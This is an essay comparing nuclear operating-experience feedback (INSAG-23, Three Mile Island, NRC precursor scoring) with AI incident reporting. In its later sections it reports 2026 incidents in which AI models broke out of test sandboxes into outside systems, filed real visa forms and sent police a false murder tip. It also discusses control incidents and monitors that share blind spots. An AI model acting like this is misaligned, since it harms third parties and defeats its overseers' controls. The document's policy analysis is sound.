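# INSAG-23: nuclear operating experience feedback as a model for learning from AI incidents

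## What INSAG-23 says and how it bears on AI

INSAG-23, *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback*, is an 18-page report from 2008 on how nuclear power plants learn, or fail to learn, from one another's mishaps. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote the report, and the agency published it in English and, in 2014, in Russian. Operating experience is whatever people learn from running a system, including events, near misses, conditions they notice and relevant research. Operating experience feedback is the whole process of collecting that experience, drawing lessons from it, passing them on and changing practice. INSAG thought the process could work better, because plants kept having events that other plants had already had and understood. Some researchers who want AI developers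 to share information about their failures have cited the nuclear industry as a precedent, so the industry's own account of where its system falls short is of some use to them.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. It was meant to open when pressure rose and close when pressure dropped. Coolant escaped through the open valve, and pressure in the system fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose. This was confusing because a high level normally means that the system has plenty of water. The operators apparently trusted the level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. The incident had no serious consequences. The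 reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and after about 20 minutes the operators shut a second valve that blocked the leak.

Both Babcock & Wilcox and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (often called the Kemeny Commission), describes how warnings from inside both organisations failed to reach plant operators. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC official pointed to the same likely operator error in January 1978, but the NRC did not notify the utilities. Meanwhile, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed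 the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told its customers about it.

Thirteen months after the engineer's memorandum, at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it was shut. Coolant drained away for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the pressurizer filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Very little radiation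 escaped, and the main effect on health was mental stress, but the commission put the direct cost at one to two billion dollars.

Davis-Besse was not the only warning. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. One of those failures happened at Three Mile Island itself, a year earlier, and the utility responded by installing the misleading light. Reports from other plants did reach the site, but the analysts who screened them had no nuclear background and sometimes took months to get them to the right person. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere. The NRC had vast amounts of information about operating plants but no systematic way to evaluate it. People raised safety issues and studied them up to a point, but nobody carried them through to a resolution, which the commission described as a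 lack of "closure."

A single memorandum is limited evidence, because an investigator who works backwards from an accident will find the warning that came true, and the commission did not say how many equally urgent warnings in the same files were not followed by accidents. It also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Still, it judged that timely attention to the earlier failures would probably have prevented the accident, and its recommendations follow from that judgment. It asked the NRC for the "systematic assessment of experience in operating reactors, with special emphasis on discovering patterns", and for clear summaries to every plant of the lessons learned at the others. It asked the industry to gather and analyse experience at all plants, to build an international network for getting the findings quickly to whoever they affected, and to set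 realistic deadlines for the resulting changes.

The two events also illustrate the field's terms. Three Mile Island was an accident, an event that causes serious harm. An incident is any event in which a system behaves unsafely, whether or not serious harm follows, although laws often define the word more narrowly. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident or caused harm but did not. Davis-Besse was a precursor, a lesser event that shares causes with a possible serious accident or forms the first part of one. A root cause is the underlying technical or organisational weakness whose removal would prevent a recurrence. One root cause here was operators' habit of judging the amount of coolant by the pressurizer level. A corrective action is a change to design, procedure, training or rules made because of a lesson. The instruction that Babcock & Wilcox never sent would have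 been one. A feedback report is a reply describing what the recipient changed as a result, which a utility could have written if the company had sent the instruction.

### Who does what

The plant operator, the company that holds the licence, has prime responsibility for safety and is the first to collect operating experience. The national regulator oversees the operator, and INSAG also expects the regulator to make sure that information about corrective actions reaches every other operator in the country.

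Two intergovernmental bodies, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), jointly run the IRS, the reporting system for nuclear plant events. It was known in 2008 as the Incident Reporting System and is now the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. Neither body licenses plants. The NEA is a semi-autonomous part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and had 31 member countries in 2015. According to its *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015), an NEA committee approved the idea of collecting such data internationally in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island increased support for it. Participation is voluntary. A national coordinator in each country selects events and submits reports, which other participating countries have been able to read online since 2006. Plant operators have a separate exchange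 through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which shares its reports only with its members.

INSAG's members come from regulators, research institutes, universities and industry. It can make recommendations to governments and companies but cannot bind them. The binding obligations are in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty. Each party undertakes to ensure that licence holders promptly report significant incidents to the regulator. It also undertakes to have programmes that collect and analyse operating experience, to act on the results, and to share important experience with international bodies and with other operators and regulators.

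### The central inference

INSAG-23 makes its argument in three paragraphs. INSAG claims that in any human activity, less serious events almost always precede a serious accident, so people who learned from these precursors and acted on the lessons could make the accident much less likely. It acknowledges that nuclear safety had improved markedly around the world, in part because of operating experience feedback. Yet events important to safety kept recurring, even though every party had stated at the Convention's review meetings that it had a feedback programme in place. INSAG concludes that the programmes are less effective than they could be and that strengthening them would considerably improve safety.

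INSAG makes this argument briefly and gives no figures for it. Repeated events can also increase for reasons unrelated to learning. A larger fleet running for more years will produce more of them, old plants develop faults that young ones do not have, and a regulator that looks harder will find more. To tell these explanations apart, one would want a rate of recurrence per year of reactor operation under constant reporting rules. IRS data cannot provide this rate because each country decides what to submit. The NEA found that some countries reported only highly significant events while others also reported lesser ones. The IRS review for 2005 to 2008 drew on about 200 event reports, and the one for 2015 to 2017 drew on 246. That increase could come from countries reporting more readily as easily as from worse operation.

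Some of these rival explanations are weaker than others, however. Fleet size can explain the number of events, but not why the same root cause recurs at a plant whose staff could have read about it. Ageing is a weak explanation for a similar reason. When a component decays in one plant, the owners of similar components elsewhere need to hear of it, and INSAG wanted the international system to spread that kind of experience. Better detection is harder to dismiss, because it would produce more recorded repeats even as plants became safer, which is close to what INSAG describes.

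Individual events support INSAG's argument better than any total could, because an investigator can ask what a plant had been told and what it did about it. Three Mile Island is one such event. More recently, *Now Available*, an IAEA article on the IRS review for 2015 to 2017, cites Dian Zahradka, a senior nuclear safety officer at the agency, as saying that its Operational Safety Assessment Review Teams still identified insufficient use of operating experience as a root cause in a number of significant events. The article does not give the number, so it supports the claim that the problem persisted but does not show how large it was.

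In 2006, an NEA task group reviewed the international systems against the IAEA's own guidance. It found strengths, including the web-based databases and the network of experts. It also found that no body oversaw the systems as a whole, nobody screened events systematically at international level, and follow-up on corrective actions was mostly missing. These findings agree closely with INSAG's, but they aren't fully independent support, because the task group consulted INSAG and the NEA lists INSAG's work among its reasons for assigning the review.

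A country's statement that it has a feedback programme is poor evidence that the programme works, and some events recur because a plant failed to use a lesson available to it. Neither INSAG nor the NEA established what share of repeated events happen for this reason.

### What INSAG recommended, and what followed

INSAG-23 ends with nine paragraphs of conclusions:

1. Governments should agree on an international mechanism to coordinate and guide the system, possibly a high-level advisory group of recognised experts.
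2. Countries with nuclear installations should exchange safety information more openly, at home and abroad, in the spirit of the Convention.
3. Countries and international organisations need to commit more resources, so that reporting becomes more complete, reports improve and recipients make better use of them.
4. The system should cover conditions, observations and new information as well as events, including things that improve safety.
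5. The emphasis should move from collecting and exchanging experience to giving guidance on further safety analysis and possible improvements.
6. Reporting must connect to programmes that turn lessons into lower risk, and those who receive a report should tell everyone else what they did about it.
7. Closed expert groups that keep specialised databases for a few participants, on commercial or proprietary grounds, should share more.
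8. The nuclear industry should look for relevant lessons in other industries and from their regulators.
9. The system should preserve safety knowledge in a form that later generations of specialists can use.

The sixth repeats the Kemeny Commission's demand for closure from 29 years earlier. INSAG repeated it because it believed that very few international reports led to action in other countries. The fourth goes with a change in the criterion for reporting, from the severity of the event to the value of the lesson. Richard Meserve, then INSAG's chairman, argued in the foreword that a comparatively small investment could bring large benefits by preventing accidents, but he estimated neither the investment nor the benefits.

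It is hard to say how much INSAG influenced the changes that followed. The IAEA and the NEA had begun to revise the guidelines for the IRS in August 2007, before the report came out. By the time the IAEA published *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2010), the review of reports from 2005 to 2008, "operating experience" had replaced "incident" in the system's name. The new name fits INSAG's wish for a wider scope, but renaming the system did not by itself widen its scope. The NEA's 2015 update does not settle whether the weaknesses of 2006 remained, because it kept the old conclusions unaltered as a historical record.

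The detailed guidance is now in the IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018), usually cited as SSG-50. This series of guides began before INSAG-23. The IAEA issued the first, on reporting unusual events, in 1989, replaced it in 2006, and replaced that one with SSG-50. The guide covers the whole cycle for an operating organisation, from identifying and reporting events through screening, investigation and trend analysis to corrective action and communication. Like all IAEA safety guides, it consists of "should" statements. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists; otherwise each government decides whether to adopt them.

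The NEA (2020) published the seventh IRS review, which covers 2015 to 2017 and draws on a database to which 35 countries contribute. More than 60 per cent of the reports involved human performance, and just over 30 per cent involved management and oversight. The Kemeny Commission had likewise concluded in 1979 that the fundamental problems lay with people and organisations more than with equipment.

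### The route to AI

In AI, interest came from people who wanted developers to stop repeating one another's failures. Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers share information about AI incidents, and named nuclear power among the fields to learn from. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI systems in use, modeled on similar databases in aviation and computer security. By 2025, comparisons with nuclear technology were common enough in AI governance research for a review to map them.

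Brundage and McGregor want AI to adopt a practice common to several industries, in which organisations pool reports of what went wrong so that they can learn from each other's failures. They do not draw on INSAG-23, and no other writing on AI appears to mention it, so any point-by-point comparison has to start from the nuclear and AI documents themselves. INSAG-23 also addresses an industry that already shared reports in this way. By 2008 the nuclear industry had a treaty, national programmes and a shared online database, and INSAG was complaining that the reports in the database were poor and that little resulted from them.

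The nuclear roles of supplier and operator carry over to AI only roughly. At Three Mile Island, the supplier had the warning and the operator did not. A company that trains a large AI model often operates it too, which removes the gap between the two roles. But many other businesses build products on the same model and, like the utilities in 1978, depend on the supplier to tell them what has already gone wrong for others.

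## What should be reported: precursors, near misses and the value of a lesson

INSAG argues for reporting minor events on the grounds that precursors "would nearly always precede a serious accident", in the words of the IAEA's English summary. Taken literally, this is almost certain to be true, because any plant that runs for years will have had plenty of minor events before an accident. The claim justifies a reporting system only if the earlier events share causes with the accident, someone can notice and diagnose them in time, and removing the cause makes the accident less likely.

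### Catching a precursor in time

Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island shared causes, and several people had diagnosed the danger in time. But whether removing a cause makes a plant safer depends on the remedy. In response to an earlier valve failure, the utility at Three Mile Island had installed the light that later misled its operators.

Diagnosis can also come too late. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on judging performance when outcomes depend partly on luck, gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A precursor had occurred, but nobody analysed it in time to raise the alarm.

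AI developers may not notice an event at all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. The earliest incident happened in January 2026. Nobody could learn from it until August, when Anthropic found it while collecting records of test runs for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

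### Measuring how close an event came

The NRC tries to identify precursors before an accident happens. A review group urged it in 1978 to analyse them systematically, and after Three Mile Island the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the programme uses a risk model of each plant, which maps the combinations of failures that could damage the core and gives each failure a probability. Analysts enter what went wrong and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

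If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it was unavailable. A result of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) generally makes the event a precursor, although the threshold is higher for some events that shut the reactor down. At one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) the NRC calls it an important precursor, and at one in 1,000 (10⁻³) a significant one, which it reports to Congress.

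Suppose a fault leaves two barriers between a plant and core damage. Each barrier fails once in 100 demands, and neither failure makes the other more likely. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which makes the fault an important precursor. This result depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If the same faulty maintenance procedure affected both, the second might fail in one in ten cases where the first did. The chance would then be 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, and the fault would be a significant precursor.

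US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 described precursors. In one, at South Texas, nothing had happened, but a pressurizer relief valve, the type that stuck at Davis-Besse, had been out of order for a year. On a preliminary estimate, this raised the chance of core damage by about three in a million. An inspection finding revealed a tenth precursor, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant, on which the plant had not filed a report.

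### What the scores can and cannot predict

The NRC has also scored events from before the programme existed, and these scores support the objection that precursors are easiest to recognise in hindsight. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 10⁻³, just enough to count as significant. Ten other significant precursors occurred at US plants between that event and the accident at Three Mile Island, of which eight scored higher and two scored the same. The highest score was 0.3, about 300 times that of Davis-Besse, for an event at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978, when an instrument failure left the operators unaware that the steam generators were running dry. Anyone ranking events by these scores in 1978 would have had little reason to start with Davis-Besse, which was important mainly because it showed how operators would misread their instruments.

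Another objection is that frequent minor events may reveal little about rare severe ones. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total calculated risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of danger. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an analysis of nuclear incidents and accidents, also found evidence that the most severe events differ statistically from smaller ones. If so, extrapolating from minor events cannot show how often disasters will happen.

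The risk models may be wrong as well. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses such models predict with the losses from 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the models implied. The comparison with power plants is rough because the events came from several kinds of nuclear facility, but it is a good reason to treat the NRC's scores as a ranking and not as probabilities.

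The precursor argument depends on severe accidents sharing causes with lesser events, and neither study tests whether they do. A valve can stick harmlessly many times before it contributes to a disaster, which will then look like an outlier in the loss figures even though its cause was familiar. Reports of minor events are more useful for finding weak points than for forecasting. The IAEA recommends tracking low-level events and near misses because serious incidents become too rare to analyse statistically, while minor ones still show which barriers fail most often. The NRC, for example, counted 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, equalling the programme's record, although precursors as a whole were not increasing.

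### Why AI has no such calculation

*The fair reward problem* points out that most industries lack the detailed risk models that make these scores possible. AI lacks them too. Nuclear analysts agree that core damage is the outcome to avoid, have mapped many of the routes to it, and can use tests of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump fails. Advanced AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage and no comparable map. An AI model's failure rate changes with the task and the instructions, and can change again when the developer releases a new version. The barriers are also hard to treat as independent. When a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spot, as with the two barriers that shared a faulty maintenance procedure.

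Anthropic's searches give rates of break-ins, but not the probability that a break-in would lead to serious harm, which an equivalent of the NRC's score would require. The company first found three break-ins among roughly 141,000 records of test runs, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative because Anthropic had chosen runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet.

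### Selecting by the lesson

The IAEA's INSAG-23 bases reporting on the safety significance of the lesson rather than of the event, which does not require such a score. This criterion would include the low-level events and near misses that many countries left out of the IRS, even though others could have learned from them. The system would also include early signs of deteriorating safety, weaknesses that the risk models did not fully cover, and research findings, even if no incident prompted the research.

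INSAG also suggested a practical sign that a lesson is worth sharing, namely that it led someone to make a significant change to equipment, working practice or management. One weakness of the criterion is that the people writing the report have to judge a lesson's value to others whose systems they may not know well. The criterion is also harder to enforce than a rule about harm, because a regulator can establish whether somebody was injured much more easily than whether a company should have recognised a lesson.

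Two AI cases from 2026 show what difference the criterion would make. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised.

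The consequences of this incident hardly justify a report, and Anthropic itself rated the real-world impact as minimal. The lesson is more valuable because it applies to any developer that tests agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with access to the internet. When a practice environment breaks, an agent may carry on in the real one, so testers need to make sure that it can't. One report would be enough to pass this on. The model was still filing applications three months after the first ones, so the incident was also a repeated event of the kind that worried INSAG, within a single company.

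The other case did more damage. According to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly confirmed that the attack had come from a test of an OpenAI model. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

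Yet the lesson helped a competitor almost immediately. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own supposedly sealed tests had been connected to the internet, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. By 30 July Anthropic had found and published three break-ins, the earliest from April. California law did not require the OpenAI event to be reported, but its disclosure led another developer to discover incidents it had missed for months. Both cases therefore favour INSAG's criterion, although they were picked because they became public and so cannot show how many worthless reports it would produce.

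### What current rules capture

Most of the legal definitions depend on harm or on the risk of a catastrophe. The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger |
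| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Close to California's definition | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the voluntary code of practice |
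| US federal practices of October 2026, voluntary | Control incidents and near misses during training and evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA | None that binds developers |

SB 53 covers deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The European rules caught more in the Hugging Face case, in that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. All the deadlines run from discovery, so none would have produced an earlier report of Anthropic's January break-in, which the company did not know about until August.

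The federal practices are closest to what INSAG had in mind. They come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In Hoefer's description of them, a control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify without harming outsiders, but not if an attacker directed the agent's actions, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. A near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, although they caused no harm.

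Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the White House had taken a more active stance after Anthropic's disclosure. Its AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process.

AI developers mostly share lessons that do not come from an incident through channels other than incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification, from voluntary information sharing, such as when a developer informally briefs an agency on a new capability or early results from its own testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities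 of concern. The agreement covers some of what INSAG wanted to add, because a dangerous capability is a condition rather than an event. The institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear.

### How wide to cast the net

GovAI wants the mandatory rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara argues that the existing rules are failing to reveal incidents. Several jurisdictions already require reports, yet the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were breached and AI firms that chose to disclose them. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both arose during testing, so a rule that covers only harm from released products would miss them.

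One objection to a broad rule is that it produces more reports than people can read properly. The NRC's commissioners had this worry in 1998, when they told the precursor programme not to spend scarce resources on incidents that posed little risk. The NRC can follow that instruction because it has written screening criteria, a risk model for every plant and fewer than 200 reports a year. An AI regulator has no such risk model and far more records to screen. In Anthropic's wider search, an initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which the company had Claude review. They contained the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

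Most of those flagged records were not near misses in any useful sense, so the comparison exaggerates the burden. The definition of a near miss still matters a great deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. For an agent that takes millions of actions, this could cover almost anything. The federal definition is narrower because it requires a foreseeable risk that the agent will escape its operator's control, but developers could still disagree about what was foreseeable.

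A rule could limit the number of reports by requiring an individual report only when an agent has defeated a control or reached a real outside system without permission. Developers could group repeated events of the same kind into one report and submit lesser events as periodic counts, which would be enough to show that a barrier keeps failing. Reporting research findings and other lessons that didn't come from an event would stay voluntary, since a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had withheld one.

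## Why reports are withheld, late or unclear

Reporting criteria achieve little if the people who know about an event would rather keep quiet. The IAEA's INSAG-23 acknowledges that reporting a failure may have unpleasant consequences, real or only expected, and that a country may fear looking bad abroad. It calls such reluctance unacceptable. It says that regulators should stop tolerating operators who withhold reports for these reasons, and that every country should keep to the same standard because they all benefit from frank reporting.

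A plant that reports an event bears the burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other plants. A regulator can act against a plant for not reporting only if it learns of the event some other way. The 1998 guidelines for the IRS, the international reporting system, listed criteria for reporting but let each national organisation choose what to submit, so a country could leave out an embarrassing event without breaking any rule. INSAG did not estimate how often this happened, and some of the missing reports may be due more to a shortage of staff than to fear.

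### Reports that don't help the reader

INSAG was also unhappy with many of the reports that countries did send. Some came late or were too unclear for readers abroad to get the main point in time. Others left out the root cause or the corrective action. Readers who asked questions often got no answer or a poor one.

INSAG thought a useful report should warn readers of a risk they have overlooked or underrated, describe what the plant is doing to prevent a repeat, and ideally suggest what readers should check at their own plants. It wanted less technical detail and more on root causes, which recur across reactor designs because people tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. Its examples include weak design processes, inadequate inspections, unclear responsibility and pressure to keep producing. If a valve fails after a maintenance crew hurried to restart the reactor, a plant with a different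 make of valve may learn nothing from the valve's specifications but a good deal from knowing that the crew was rushed. Managers have reason to leave out production pressure, because it reflects on them. An author who wants to protect them can satisfy a reporting rule with a long technical description that doesn't mention it.

INSAG proposed three successive reports to deal with lateness. The organisation reports the facts as soon as it knows them, an assessment once experts in its own country have studied the event, and the corrective actions once it has chosen them or carried them out. If readers' questions reveal a gap, it issues a corrected version. Readers therefore get a warning before the plant has solved every problem. But early reports will contain mistakes, and some readers will act on them without seeing the correction.

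Anthropic's reports on its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests followed roughly this pattern. A month after the initial account of 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators, while the analysis continued. Anthropic published the full assessment on 9 September. Publishing the changes first was sensible, because other developers could copy them straight away.

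The July report was also incomplete, as one would expect from INSAG's scheme. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on a search by an AI agent so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search had missed the January break-in. The same outside partner had built all four tests, which is useful for any developer that buys tests to know.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

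On the night of 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

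Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine more. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but the two delays have different remedies. With a deadline of 24 hours from discovery, the police would have heard only about eight days sooner, still more than ten weeks after the tip. To shorten the 72 days, Anthropic would have needed monitoring that detected the form when the model submitted it. A control that blocked the submission would have been better still.

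The nine-day delay is harder to excuse than its length suggests. In a note quoted by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic wrote that it shared the finding with the police on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". (The police give the date as 7 October, perhaps because Anthropic notified them that day and met them on the 8th.) INSAG proposed its immediate first report to prevent this kind of delay. Anthropic had some reason to check first, since a model might have drafted a tip without sending it, but the police could check that quickly. Once they knew of the tip, they found it in the website's records and saw that it had gone to spam and nobody had forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam, so this may have been luck. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have followed a false lead for weeks.

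Anthropic published the facts of the incident, its assessment and its corrective actions together on 9 October. Under INSAG's scheme, it would have reported them in stages. In late September, it would have told the police what the model had sent and when. An assessment would have followed, covering the gap in the instructions and Anthropic's view that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. In the last report, Anthropic would have described its corrective actions, which were to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable, and to build tools that, in its tests, blocked every case it had described.

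Disclosure eleven days after discovery is quick for developers who only want to learn from the incident. The police needed just the basic facts, but they needed them sooner. After the disclosure, US officials said that AI firms must notify affected parties as well as fix security incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

Anthropic at least published a cause and a remedy without outside pressure. During a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites. Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached the company, according to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny cites. Google says the model stopped each time, but other developers could not learn from the incident until Google disclosed it.

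### Confidential exchange among operators

Members of WANO, the plant operators' association, believe that keeping their event reports confidential makes sharing them more useful. A plant manager will probably describe a mistake more fully to people who run similar plants than to a regulator or a newspaper. INSAG accepted the members' position, particularly because operators have prime responsibility for safety, but it urged WANO to pass the key lessons to regulators and intergovernmental bodies.

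INSAG was more critical of the closed technical databases set up under the NEA. Each covers a narrow subject, such as fires, pipe failures or computer-based safety systems, in which failures are too rare for any one country to find a pattern. The databases need data from as many countries as possible, yet most had few participants, and proprietary restrictions kept the data from wider use. INSAG-23 also says the data are good and consistent because specialists take part directly. INSAG urged more openness but did not consider whether those specialists would then contribute less.

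The US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets candour from peer inspection at least as much as from confidentiality. The industry founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the other companies' chief executives, but does not publish it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Managers can therefore admit a weakness without publicity, but they would find it difficult to hide one from experienced inspectors, and a bad grade leads to higher premiums and damages the company's standing in the industry.

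INPO also has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

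In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj says AI companies could follow the nuclear industry's example. He argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow. He considers government regulation essential, but also wants the companies to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

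AI developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But the pressure to follow a reckless competitor is also a reason to expect self-regulation to fail. In 1979 most US utilities sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a company that skimped on safety did not take customers from its neighbours. AI developers compete directly, and one that slows down to fix a problem may lose business to one that doesn't. They also have less reason to comply with their own rules than INPO's members had, because they have no mutual insurer that charges more for bad grades and no regulator that inspects every developer as the NRC inspects every plant. ABC News reported that in September 2026 their leaders signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". Bhardwaj's proposal could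 work for exchanging lessons, but only if someone outside the companies can penalise them.

### The AI Incident Database and the fear of lawsuits

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on what journalists and others have already published. People submit reports, editors check them and group those about the same event, and annotators classify the incidents. The database is useful for establishing that a kind of harm has happened, whom it affected and whether another company later repeated it. It cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the uses that went well and press attention varies.

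Public reports seldom establish causes either. In the Philadelphia case, there was nothing public to collect until October, because even the police didn't know about the tip. A reporter who found the tip earlier could have described a false statement on a police form, but not the gap in the model's instructions, which only Anthropic could see. One of the database's classification schemes deals with this by having annotators mark a technical cause as known or merely potential.

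Sean McGregor, who started the project in 2018, expected companies and governments to collect their own records and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this network has not formed as he hoped, and mainly blames liability. Someone who sues for damages has to establish harm, and an incident record documents it. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents and use any frank account of what went wrong. The companies that can best explain a failure therefore have the most reason not to write the explanation down. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending.

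McGregor thinks governments have held back from collecting data on harm for a related reason. Nearly everyone benefits when a government collects data on security flaws, but data on harm could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, which makes it politically harder to collect.

This explanation is plausible, but McGregor infers it from the companies' incentives and cites no company that gave it as a reason. A verdict in 2026 also cannot explain why companies did not contribute in earlier years. They had simpler reasons too, since nobody required them to contribute and they would have got little in return. Still, the disclosures of 2026 fit the argument fairly well. The unintended actions that Anthropic published in October had done little damage, so potential plaintiffs had little to claim for. An equally frank account of a chatbot's part in a user's suicide would be far riskier.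 Even an incident during testing can lead to a lawsuit. ABC News reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted one against OpenAI, which had publicly confirmed that its model was responsible.

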